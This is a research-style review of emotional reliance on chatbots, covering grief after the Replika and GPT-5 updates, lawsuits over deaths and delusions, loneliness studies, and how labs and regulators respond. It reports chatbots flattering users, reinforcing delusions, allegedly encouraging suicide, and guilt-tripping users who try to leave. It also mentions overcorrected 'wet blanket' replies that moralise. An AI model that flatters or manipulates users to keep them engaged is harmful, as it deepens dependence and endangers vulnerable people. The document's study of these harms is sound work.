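Some people have grieved when a company changed their chatbot, and some families blame a chatbot for a relative's death. By late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Studies of larger groups mostly find small effects, and it is often unclear whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it. In one randomised trial, people felt less lonely after two weeks without AI, but most of them had been using it for work.

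### Grief after an update

In February 2023 Luka, the company that makes the companion app Replika, abruptly stopped the chatbot from engaging in erotic roleplay. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the change also affected adult subscribers in other countries. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), some of them experienced the change as a romantic rejection.

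Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied the Replika update and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic. They treated both as natural experiments, events they had not arranged but could study by comparing users' posts from before and after. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to the two products. In the 30 days after each update, the negative share of posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20 per cent for Replika and 15 per cent for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

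The timing is good evidence that the updates caused the distress, since users' existing unhappiness would not have jumped in the same month. But the percentages are shares of posts rather than of people, and upset people probably post more. Reddit users are also more likely than most to use chatbots heavily. The researchers counted words and did not assess anyone's health.

The same team asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their chatbot, compared with a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the chatbot, but expected to mourn it more than any of the others. Only the loss of a beloved pet ranked higher. People often mispredict their feelings, but these predictions fit what users wrote after the real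 update.

De Freitas does not think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself, and says it can give people a sense of security. But he sees a danger that a company's decisions can then hurt them. Those decisions include what to charge for. Scientific American reports that companion apps often charge 10 to 20 US dollars a month for extra features, and that Replika users have to pay before the chatbot can be their "partner" or "spouse".

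The GPT-5 launch also shows how attachment can make a training fault harder to fix. Researchers had spent two years asking companies to make chatbots less flattering, but when OpenAI did so, some users lost the warmth they had come to rely on. Correcting a flattering model may cause the most distress to the people it has affected most.

### Deaths and delusions in court

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders, and Google. Character.AI is a service where people talk to chatbot characters, most of them made by other users. Garcia alleged that long, intimate conversations with the company's chatbots had led her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to take his own life, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

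The defendants argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech ruled out all her claims, and that the app was not a product in the legal sense. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records from an app company, quotes her as "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. In cases of emotional reliance, a parent could therefore challenge how a company built a companion without having to show that any particular sentence was unlawful.

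No court decided whether the allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia dropped the case on 15 October, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection.

OpenAI faces a larger group of lawsuits. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 of them so that one court could handle their shared questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the lawyers' summary of eight cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, the youngest of whom was Adam Raine, from California. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the suits arise from GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to that model in April 2025.

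State governments have sued as well. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. The 2021 harm taxonomies raised the same concerns, which the states now present as consumer deception.

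| Cases | What the plaintiffs allege | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI and others | A defective app caused a boy's death | Settled and dismissed; no finding on the facts |
| Other families against Character.AI | Chatbots manipulated and isolated children and exposed them to sexual content | Three more suits settled and dismissed |
| Coordinated ChatGPT cases in California | ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm | Unresolved, with new cases expected to join |
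| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | The company misled the public about safety | No ruling |

Lawsuits are an important source of evidence because conversations with chatbots are usually private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is therefore reading court documents to learn how ordinary use becomes dangerous. But lawyers choose the passages that help their clients, and people sue only when something has gone badly wrong. Even a complete transcript cannot show what a person would have done without the chatbot. Many people who die by suicide were already ill or in distress, and a chatbot could have made things worse, made no difference or delayed the death. A settlement doesn't establish which of these happened.

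### Conversations that reinforced delusions

One evening in April 2025, Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to the beach to watch the sunset with a fellow writer named Aven, who never came. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* presents her as one of several ChatGPT users who came to believe things that were not true.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a team led by Jared Moore at Stanford collected chat logs from 19 people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The participants were recruited through an advertisement, word of mouth, or a support organisation called the Human Line Project. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that the logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. The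 researchers labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour and found that more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, for example telling users that their ideas were hugely important.

The study covers many messages but only 19 people, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such delusions are. It also lacks a comparison group, which makes the 70 per cent hard to interpret. In the Stanford study of ordinary requests for advice, chatbots also validated users' feelings in most of their answers. The two teams measured different things, but if chatbots flatter nearly everyone, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 people became deluded.

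People who grew attached to chatbots may have differed in how vulnerable they were or how long they kept talking. In a lawsuit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder says he told ChatGPT about intense delusions and that it drove him deeper into them. By his account, the illness came first and the chatbot made it worse. A friend who heard the same ideas would probably have objected or called for help. Moore concludes only that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these episodes.

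### Lonely people and chatbots

Court cases and chat logs come from people who were badly hurt. To learn about other users, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI and analysed 4,664 conversations donated by 237 of them in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025). The study later appeared in Nature Human Behaviour as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026).

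In the study, 11.8 per cent of participants said they used chatbots mainly for companionship, but 51 per cent described theirs in words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". The researchers measured companionship by people's stated purpose, by these descriptions and by the content of their chats. On all three measures, people who used chatbots more for companionship reported lower well-being. Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey answers, though not in the analysis of chat logs, so counting hours of use would be a poor test for harm.

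Diyi Yang, who led the research, said in a summary from Stanford (2026) that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". This goes further than the evidence, because the survey questioned each person only once and people with fewer close relationships were more likely to use a chatbot for company. The paper acknowledges that people with low well-being may seek out chatbots. A more useful result is that the link between having few friends and low well-being was no weaker among people who used chatbots for company. It should have been weaker if the chatbots made up for a lack of friends.

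In *Living with AI Companions*, a second study by much the same team, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots heavily at the start also tended to use them more for companionship by the end, which fits the Google DeepMind researchers' expectation that closeness develops over many conversations.

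How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later, after the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and current use. People who were using them intensively at the end reported lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with others in person. But the effect was tiny. Each standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) of more intensive use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations.

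The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers measured current use, time with others and final well-being in the same survey. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and talk to a chatbot instead. Nearly 63 per cent of the original participants did not return, and the heaviest users were among the most likely to drop out. The researchers adjusted for this, but they cannot know how those people would have answered.

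Other long-term studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use can each increase the other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study, published in Psychological Science, of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots for company, and this use seemed to make them lonelier. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that a two-year study led by Aalto University in Finland found comfort in the short term but possible damage to human relationships later. If loneliness and chatbot use do increase each other, even a small effect could build up in someone who started out lonely.

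### Experiments on company and its absence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. Voice at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to produce less emotional dependence than free conversation did, which suggests that intimacy does not simply lead to reliance.

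In a randomised trial of ChatGPT use, participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were also lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants chose how long to talk, so this finding is a correlation. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether they would have been better off without it.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for a day, spent more time socialising and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they had started using AI again. The result needs repeating because the effect on loneliness was small and the statistical evidence was modest (p =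 0.03). Participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have made a special effort to see friends.

About 84 per cent of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, and most were not in love with a chatbot. Without AI, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. Asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet, unlike asking ChatGPT, may lead to having lunch together.

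OpenAI and MIT, in their parallel analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, found that emotional engagement was rare and concentrated among a small group of heavy users. Zhao and colleagues cite a separate analysis in which only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. But a small share of messages can come from many people. Boles cites a poll in which 27 per cent of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

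There is also evidence of benefit. In the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching online videos. The effect held over a week of use. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3 per cent said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve the same caution as the lawsuits, because nobody knows what would have happened to those students without the app. A chatbot that brings relief after a conversation could also do harm over a year.

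In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues also examined how companion chatbots on six popular apps responded to 1,200 farewells. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as neutral replies did. People kept talking more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment.

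This resembles the earlier example of the man who stays because a chatbot says it will be lonely without him. It shows that real products use such pressure and that it works even on people with little history with the chatbot. The experiments measured extra messages, some of which were probably complaints, and did not follow participants afterwards, so they do not show that the tactics cause lasting dependence.

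### Attachment, addiction or habit?

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies in the journal Addictive Behaviors Reports. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction. People's involvement varied widely. In psychology, attachment usually involves turning to someone when distressed, feeling safer in their presence and suffering when separated from them. A diagnosis of behavioural addiction usually requires that people lose control of a habit and continue it despite serious harm.

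The review gives reason to be cautious about the word "addiction" in lawsuits and headlines. It reports a lack of proof that people are addicted, though with so few studies, addiction can't be ruled out. A paper in JMIR Mental Health, which Harrison Dupré (2026) covers in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, uses the looser term "addiction-like attachment" for one of the worst outcomes, alongside worsening symptoms and self-harm. The paper also lists benefits, including short-term relief of loneliness.

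Users' own accounts vary just as much. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. In 71 per cent, the writer mentioned no harm. Emotional dependency or addiction came up in 9.5 per cent, and confusion about what was real in 4.6 per cent. Only 1.1 per cent described replacing human relationships with AI ones. People who enjoy these relationships are more likely to join such a community, and those badly hurt may have left, so the rate of harm among all users could be higher.

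People can be emotionally reliant on a chatbot, in the sense the early ethics writers meant, whether or not psychologists decide that such attachment counts as addiction. A man who no longer calls his sister because he talks to a chatbot every night has lost something, even if a clinician would not diagnose him with an addiction.

### What the early lists foresaw

The harm taxonomies and alignment essays of 2021 and 2022 anticipated some of this, though often in a sentence or two.

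| Harm | Foreseen by 2022? | Main later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less contact with other people | Yes, by Dinan and colleagues | Small correlations over a year or more |
| Pressure on users to stay | Yes, by Kenton and colleagues and by Barnes | Real farewells, and experiments |
| Encouragement of suicide | Yes, by Dinan and colleagues and in DeepMind's taxonomy | Allegations in lawsuits |
| Reinforced delusions | Only in part | Chat logs from 19 people; allegations in lawsuits |
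| Grief when a company changes a chatbot | No | Reddit posts before and after two updates |
| Loneliness from using AI for work | No | One randomised trial |

Dinan and colleagues came closest to predicting emotional reliance with their imaginary companion, but real users may already have been experiencing the harm. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, studied 582 Reddit posts about mental health that Replika users wrote between 2017 and 2021. They found that emotional dependence had harmed some users, including people who felt the chatbot had needs they had to meet. Many of these posts were public while DeepMind's team was compiling its list.

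The yea-sayer effect, in which a chatbot goes along with harmful things a user says, was the closest anyone came to foreseeing reinforced delusions. But Dinan and colleagues had prejudice and self-harm in mind. A user who believes he has made a great scientific discovery has said nothing hateful or dangerous, and agreeing with him once does little damage. The harm comes from hundreds of such replies, so a list of bad outputs is poorly suited to capture it.

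In its taxonomy, DeepMind expected that human-like chatbots would disappoint people who tried to use them for something they could not do. Replika users instead mourned a chatbot that had done what they wanted until its maker changed it. Researchers compiling the early lists were looking for what a chatbot might do to its user, so they had little reason to consider what would happen when a company took it away.

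The loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found is even further from what the taxonomies described, because it can arise without the user believing the machine is a person, misplacing trust in it or bonding with it emotionally. When a chatbot correctly answers a dull question about work, the user can lose a reason to talk to someone.

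## What did laboratories and regulators do about the listed harms?

Companies named most of these harms in public documents before testing for them. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were training their chatbots not to encourage dependence, and Anthropic was also publishing results on flattery, but few tests for these harms could stop a release. Manipulation is the main exception, because Google DeepMind and the European Union treat its most severe forms as a reason to hold back a model. Legislators have imposed most of the outright restrictions, mainly to protect children.

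### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind began turning its taxonomy into training within a year. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, described Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions and could show evidence from a Google search. They gave it 23 rules, four of them about seeming human. Sparrow was not to:

- pretend to have a body
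- build a relationship with the user
- claim to have preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs
- pretend to have a human identity or life history

An appendix cites the taxonomy's passage on how anthropomorphism can lead to overreliance as the source of all four rules. Six members of the taxonomy team, including Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel, helped choose the rules. The developers worked from published lists because their starting model seldom wrote anything harmful unless provoked, so they had few failures to learn from. They chose only harms that a rule could describe and that human feedback could reduce.

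The rule against relationships went beyond the taxonomy, which had no entry for emotional reliance. The Sparrow team classed this rule, too, as a protection against misplaced trust.

To train Sparrow, the researchers collected two kinds of judgement. In one task, people picked the best of several possible replies. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it and recorded whether they had succeeded. The researchers used the first set for ordinary preference training and the second to train a model that predicted whether a reply broke a given rule. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Sparrow for doing well on both. The best version also wrote eight candidate replies each time and sent the one with the highest score.

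When two people read the same conversation, they agreed more about whether it broke any of the specific harm rules (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether it was harmful in general (0.37). A detailed harm list therefore has a practical advantage, since people can judge "claims to have feelings" more consistently than "harms the user".

People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. According to DeepMind (2022), the original model broke rules roughly three times as often. But training did not help with the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice. Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a medical answer, so it might still have told the man with stomach pains what was wrong with him instead of suggesting a doctor. Glaese and colleagues also suspected a conflict within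 their own method, because many of the people who picked the best replies had never worked on the rules and may have rewarded replies that broke them.

The four rules about seeming human were not among those failures, but they were harder to apply than they look. In one conversation, a user who wanted a boyfriend told Sparrow they would like someone kind and caring, "like you". Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love, then added that it was "clearly not a male". The rule against claiming a human identity mentions gender, but two of the researchers thought the exchange was good before another pointed out that Sparrow had not made clear it had no gender.

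Glaese and colleagues did not measure the harm that these four rules were meant to prevent. People called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy after about 70 per cent of conversations, compared with 54 per cent for the original model without search. Sparrow may have deserved the extra trust, because its answers were also more accurate. To test whether the rules reduced overreliance, they would have had to count how many of Sparrow's wrong answers people accepted with and without the rules. They acknowledged that judging truth and evidence only in a model's output overlooks what happens in readers' minds.

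They also judged rule-breaking within single conversations, which are too short for anyone to become attached. DeepMind also never released Sparrow to the public in this form. VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* reported that the company considered it a proof of concept that was not ready for release.

### OpenAI's changing list

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it discussed overreliance in the system card, a document describing the model's risks and test results. OpenAI warned that a model's mistakes could become more dangerous as it became more accurate, because people who found it right on familiar subjects would stop checking it on others. Barnes had made much the same argument about assistant bots in 2021. OpenAI also thought that GPT-4's habit of hedging could lead users to trust it too much, since they might take caution as a sign of care. The section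 included advice and reasoning but no data on how often people accepted wrong answers.

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o added a section on anthropomorphism and emotional reliance. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation, and some early testers used language that suggested a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to study longer use. It thought such conversations might help lonely people but also reduce their need for human contact, as Dinan and colleagues had written three years earlier.

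OpenAI did run formal tests of persuasion for that card. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, then covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In the tests, GPT-4o wrote articles and held conversations intended to change people's political opinions. Overall it was no more persuasive than human writers, although it outperformed them in three of 12 comparisons. OpenAI rated the risk "medium", only just above "low". A rating of "high" would have prevented release unless the company could reduce the risk.

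In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle persuasion risks through rules for the model's behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. To qualify for the revised framework, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

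These criteria suit harms from weapons much better than harms from habits. Emotional reliance would almost certainly fail to qualify, because it grows slowly and people can often recover from it. The gradual decline in a society's reasoning that Christiano described in 2019 might be irremediable, but he argued that such losses are hard to measure.

Later that month OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o, which it soon had to withdraw. It then promised to treat faults such as deception and a bad "personality" as possible reasons to block a release, even if users liked the new version. This was a significant change, since OpenAI had released the update because users liked it. But the promise relies on the company's judgement and doesn't set a score that a model must reach.

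In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the baseline tests it runs before releasing models. OpenAI said the test checks for content that its policies forbid on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". An automatic grader marked 97 per cent of an updated GPT-5's answers as acceptable, against 50 per cent for the August version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. This makes the test demanding but probably also exaggerates the improvement, since any model will score poorly on cases selected because it handled them badly.

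OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users in a given week showed signs of heightened attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be more than a million people. The baseline test only covers the chatbot's answers, so it cannot show whether these people's lives improved. For example, a man could stop calling his sister after months of conversations even if every answer passed the test.

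OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that emotional reliance was one of six areas in which the company tested how Astra treats users under 18, and that the model did better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI trained it not to engage in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. With users of any age, it is not supposed to encourage relationships that are exclusive or create dependency. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, but because of Astra's hacking ability and autonomy rather than the risk of emotional reliance.

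### Manipulation at Google DeepMind

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless it has extra safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. DeepMind tests its models for this ability, and a model that reaches the level needs adequate safeguards before release.

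This is much narrower than the definition Kenton and colleagues wrote at DeepMind in 2021, which could cover a single man whose chatbot makes him feel guilty for leaving. His case would fall far below the framework's threshold, even if he stopped calling his sister for a year. A million such cases might reach it, but DeepMind framed the threshold around people who misuse a model, not a product that works as its developer intended.

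Some DeepMind researchers had already proposed a way to include such products. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, published in April 2024 by Iason Gabriel and more than 50 co-authors, mostly at Google DeepMind, discussed anthropomorphism, trust, manipulation, well-being and suitable relationships between people and assistants. It treated alignment as a relationship between the assistant, the user, the developer and society, and considered an assistant misaligned if it unduly favoured one of these at another's expense.

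Under this definition, a companion designed to keep lonely people talking is misaligned if the company profits and the users suffer, even though nobody made a mistake in building it. The 2021 alignment paper had excluded that case by covering only designers' mistakes. Its lead author, Zachary Kenton, also worked on the 2024 paper. The new definition made emotional reliance an alignment problem in theory, but it did not require developers to check for it before releasing a model.

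### Anthropic's constitution and tests

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which explains how the model should behave and why, and which the company uses in training. It says Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so writing it for them is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

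In 2021, Askell and colleagues left the choice of standard open. The constitution, whose main author is Amanda Askell, largely uses the preferences people would have on reflection as its standard for reliance. It also allows other companies to give Claude a different name and personality, but not to use it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example by exploiting their emotions.

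Because a statement of aims is weak evidence of how a model behaves, Anthropic has published test results on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and of encouraging delusions. Anthropic designed the tests and graded its own models, as OpenAI had done.

Training against flattery can also go too far. Anthropic reported that sycophancy had fallen markedly in Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. A model could do well on a sycophancy test by finding fault with everything, so developers need to measure both problems.

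Anthropic's documents still separate these harms, much like the two research communities of 2021. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 examined sycophancy in its alignment assessment, together with sabotage. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places user well-being among the tests of everyday safeguards, next to bias and the company's usage rules. The same card reports a test of how well a model could plan and run a covert influence campaign. This is close to the persuasion tools that worried Kokotajlo in 2020, but has little to do with a chatbot's influence on its user.

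Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out thresholds for models that could automate AI research or help people develop new biological and chemical weapons, and assesses the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings. These risks get the most formal treatment, while none of the five conversational harms has a threshold of its own.

In a June 2026 example from one of the less formal areas, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded less well than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with the problem largely by changing the standing instructions on its own website and app. This was quicker than retraining, but the new instructions would not automatically reach products that other companies had built on the same models.

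### Overreliance as a fault in design

Microsoft has the most explicit rule on overreliance. In its scoring of responsible design, a product that gets 0 or 1 for preventing overreliance fails automatically, however well it does on everything else. Its guide for product teams, *Types of AI harm*, lists overreliance alongside biased and inaccurate output, and attributes it to a product's design as much as to its model. The guide recommends putting accuracy warnings next to answers, linking clearly to sources, and adding steps that prompt people to check before they act.

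Google's designers had given similar advice in 2019, but a team could ignore advice more easily than a failing score. The score still rates the design, not how people use it. They may skip the warning or never open the sources, just as some participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues saw no need to check anything.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) also names emotional dependency as a risk of conversational AI, and describes a new policy on sensitive interactions. The company found that nearly one in five health conversations with its Copilot assistant involved someone assessing their own symptoms. In the year to June 2026, it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The company therefore has a procedure that could catch these harms, but the figure doesn't measure how often it did.

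### Official lists of risks

In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, also published a list, a profile of 12 risks from generative AI. One of them, "human-AI configuration", includes inappropriate anthropomorphism, overreliance and "emotional entanglement" with AI systems. That one category covers more of the five harms than DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy did. The profile suggests actions for organisations, but following it is voluntary.

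The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, from July 2025, has more force but covers less. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks from their most advanced models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They may release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to meet those duties.

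OpenAI signed the code a few months after it removed persuasion from its own framework, so the risk of manipulation can still delay the release of an OpenAI model in Europe. The code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. It too therefore excludes most cases of a chatbot pressing one user to stay in a conversation.

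Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether distortion is the aim or the effect. Kenton and colleagues had likewise defined manipulation without requiring a machine to intend it. Because the Act says "purposely", however, companies could still argue that training produced the behaviour by accident.

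The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired with the backing of about 30 governments, covers manipulation and threats to human autonomy. It describes how reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and a small share of companion app users show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. The report summarises evidence for policymakers and imposes no duties.

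### Laws on companion chatbots

US states have moved faster than the federal government. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots that year. By September, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine were due to follow in 2027.

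Since January 2026, California law has required companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for responding when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. A company that knows a user is a minor must also remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. The procedure for suicidal users addresses a danger that Dinan and colleagues described in 2021. The evidence for the reminders is weaker, because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were just as influenced by flattery when they knew it came from an AI system.

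Tobey and colleagues found that the state laws also commonly address chatbots that misrepresent themselves as licensed professionals. DeepMind's taxonomy had illustrated overreliance with such a case, a chatbot that claimed to be a qualified therapist. A legislature can ban this kind of claim more easily than it can stop people from trusting bad advice.

California passed a stricter law in September 2026. It requires companies to either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*.

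New York followed on 28 October with a law that bans 12 kinds of chatbot feature for minors from 1 January 2027. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that the banned features include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) also lists simulated emotional relationships and "flattery or sycophancy". *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the law also restricts simulated emotions, personal opinions and the use of things a child has confided.

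Several of these bans closely resemble Sparrow's 2022 rules against claiming feelings, stating opinions, posing as human and building relationships, but the reasons differ. DeepMind's team wanted to prevent misplaced trust in a chatbot's answers. The sponsor's memo for the New York bill, which Brinsa describes, was about chatbots that act sad when young users leave, exploiting attachment and guilt to keep them talking. Kenton and colleagues had defined this kind of manipulation in 2021, and De Freitas and colleagues had found it in companion apps in 2025.

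The ban on flattery will be hard to apply. Popular AI asks where ordinary encouragement becomes prohibited flattery, and researchers have not settled the question. A teacher who praises a child's poor first poem may be flattering the child or keeping them interested in poetry. Companies could reduce their legal risk by making chatbots colder, but this might lead to more of the discouraging replies that Anthropic noticed. Adults may be affected too, because companies have to establish that a user is an adult before offering the restricted features.

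China's internet regulator proposed broader controls in December 2025, in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. Companies would have to look for signs of dependence, remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over if a user threatened suicide. They could not design services with the goal of replacing social contact or causing addiction. The draft covered adults as well as children. However, companies that look for signs of dependence also have to analyse users' private conversations, and DeepMind's taxonomy had listed surveillance of such disclosures as a risk.

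Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue against relying on blanket restrictions or special rules for listed groups. They point out that the same sentence from an AI companion can comfort one person and trap another, and that harm often comes from a long series of replies that each look acceptable. A ban on emotional language would remove some of the comfort and leave much of the harm. Rules for minors would miss a 78-year-old with heart failure who lives alone and is grieving for a spouse.

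Xu and colleagues propose that chatbots respond to signs of a risky situation, such as growing exclusivity or distress when the chatbot is unavailable, whoever the user is. This approach fits the evidence on reinforced delusions better than testing single answers does. But they support it with philosophical argument and do not test it, and it would require chatbots to recognise these signs reliably. They also accept that age may be the only useful guide for minors, because the most important risk to them often doesn't show in the conversation.

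### What can stop a release?

In the table below, a harm "can block a release" if a company has committed to withholding or delaying a model because of it, or if a product can fail a formal review over it. The company entries combine safety frameworks, system cards and other published policies. Anthropomorphism appears only in the last column, except in New York's law.

| Framework | Tests for | Can block a release over | Names without a release test |
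|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Emotional reliance | Sycophancy, under its 2025 promise | Manipulation, in rules on behaviour and use |
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation | Manipulation on a severe scale | Anthropomorphism, overreliance and emotional reliance, in its 2024 ethics paper |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy; influence campaigns | None of the five by name | Overreliance and emotional reliance, in the constitution |
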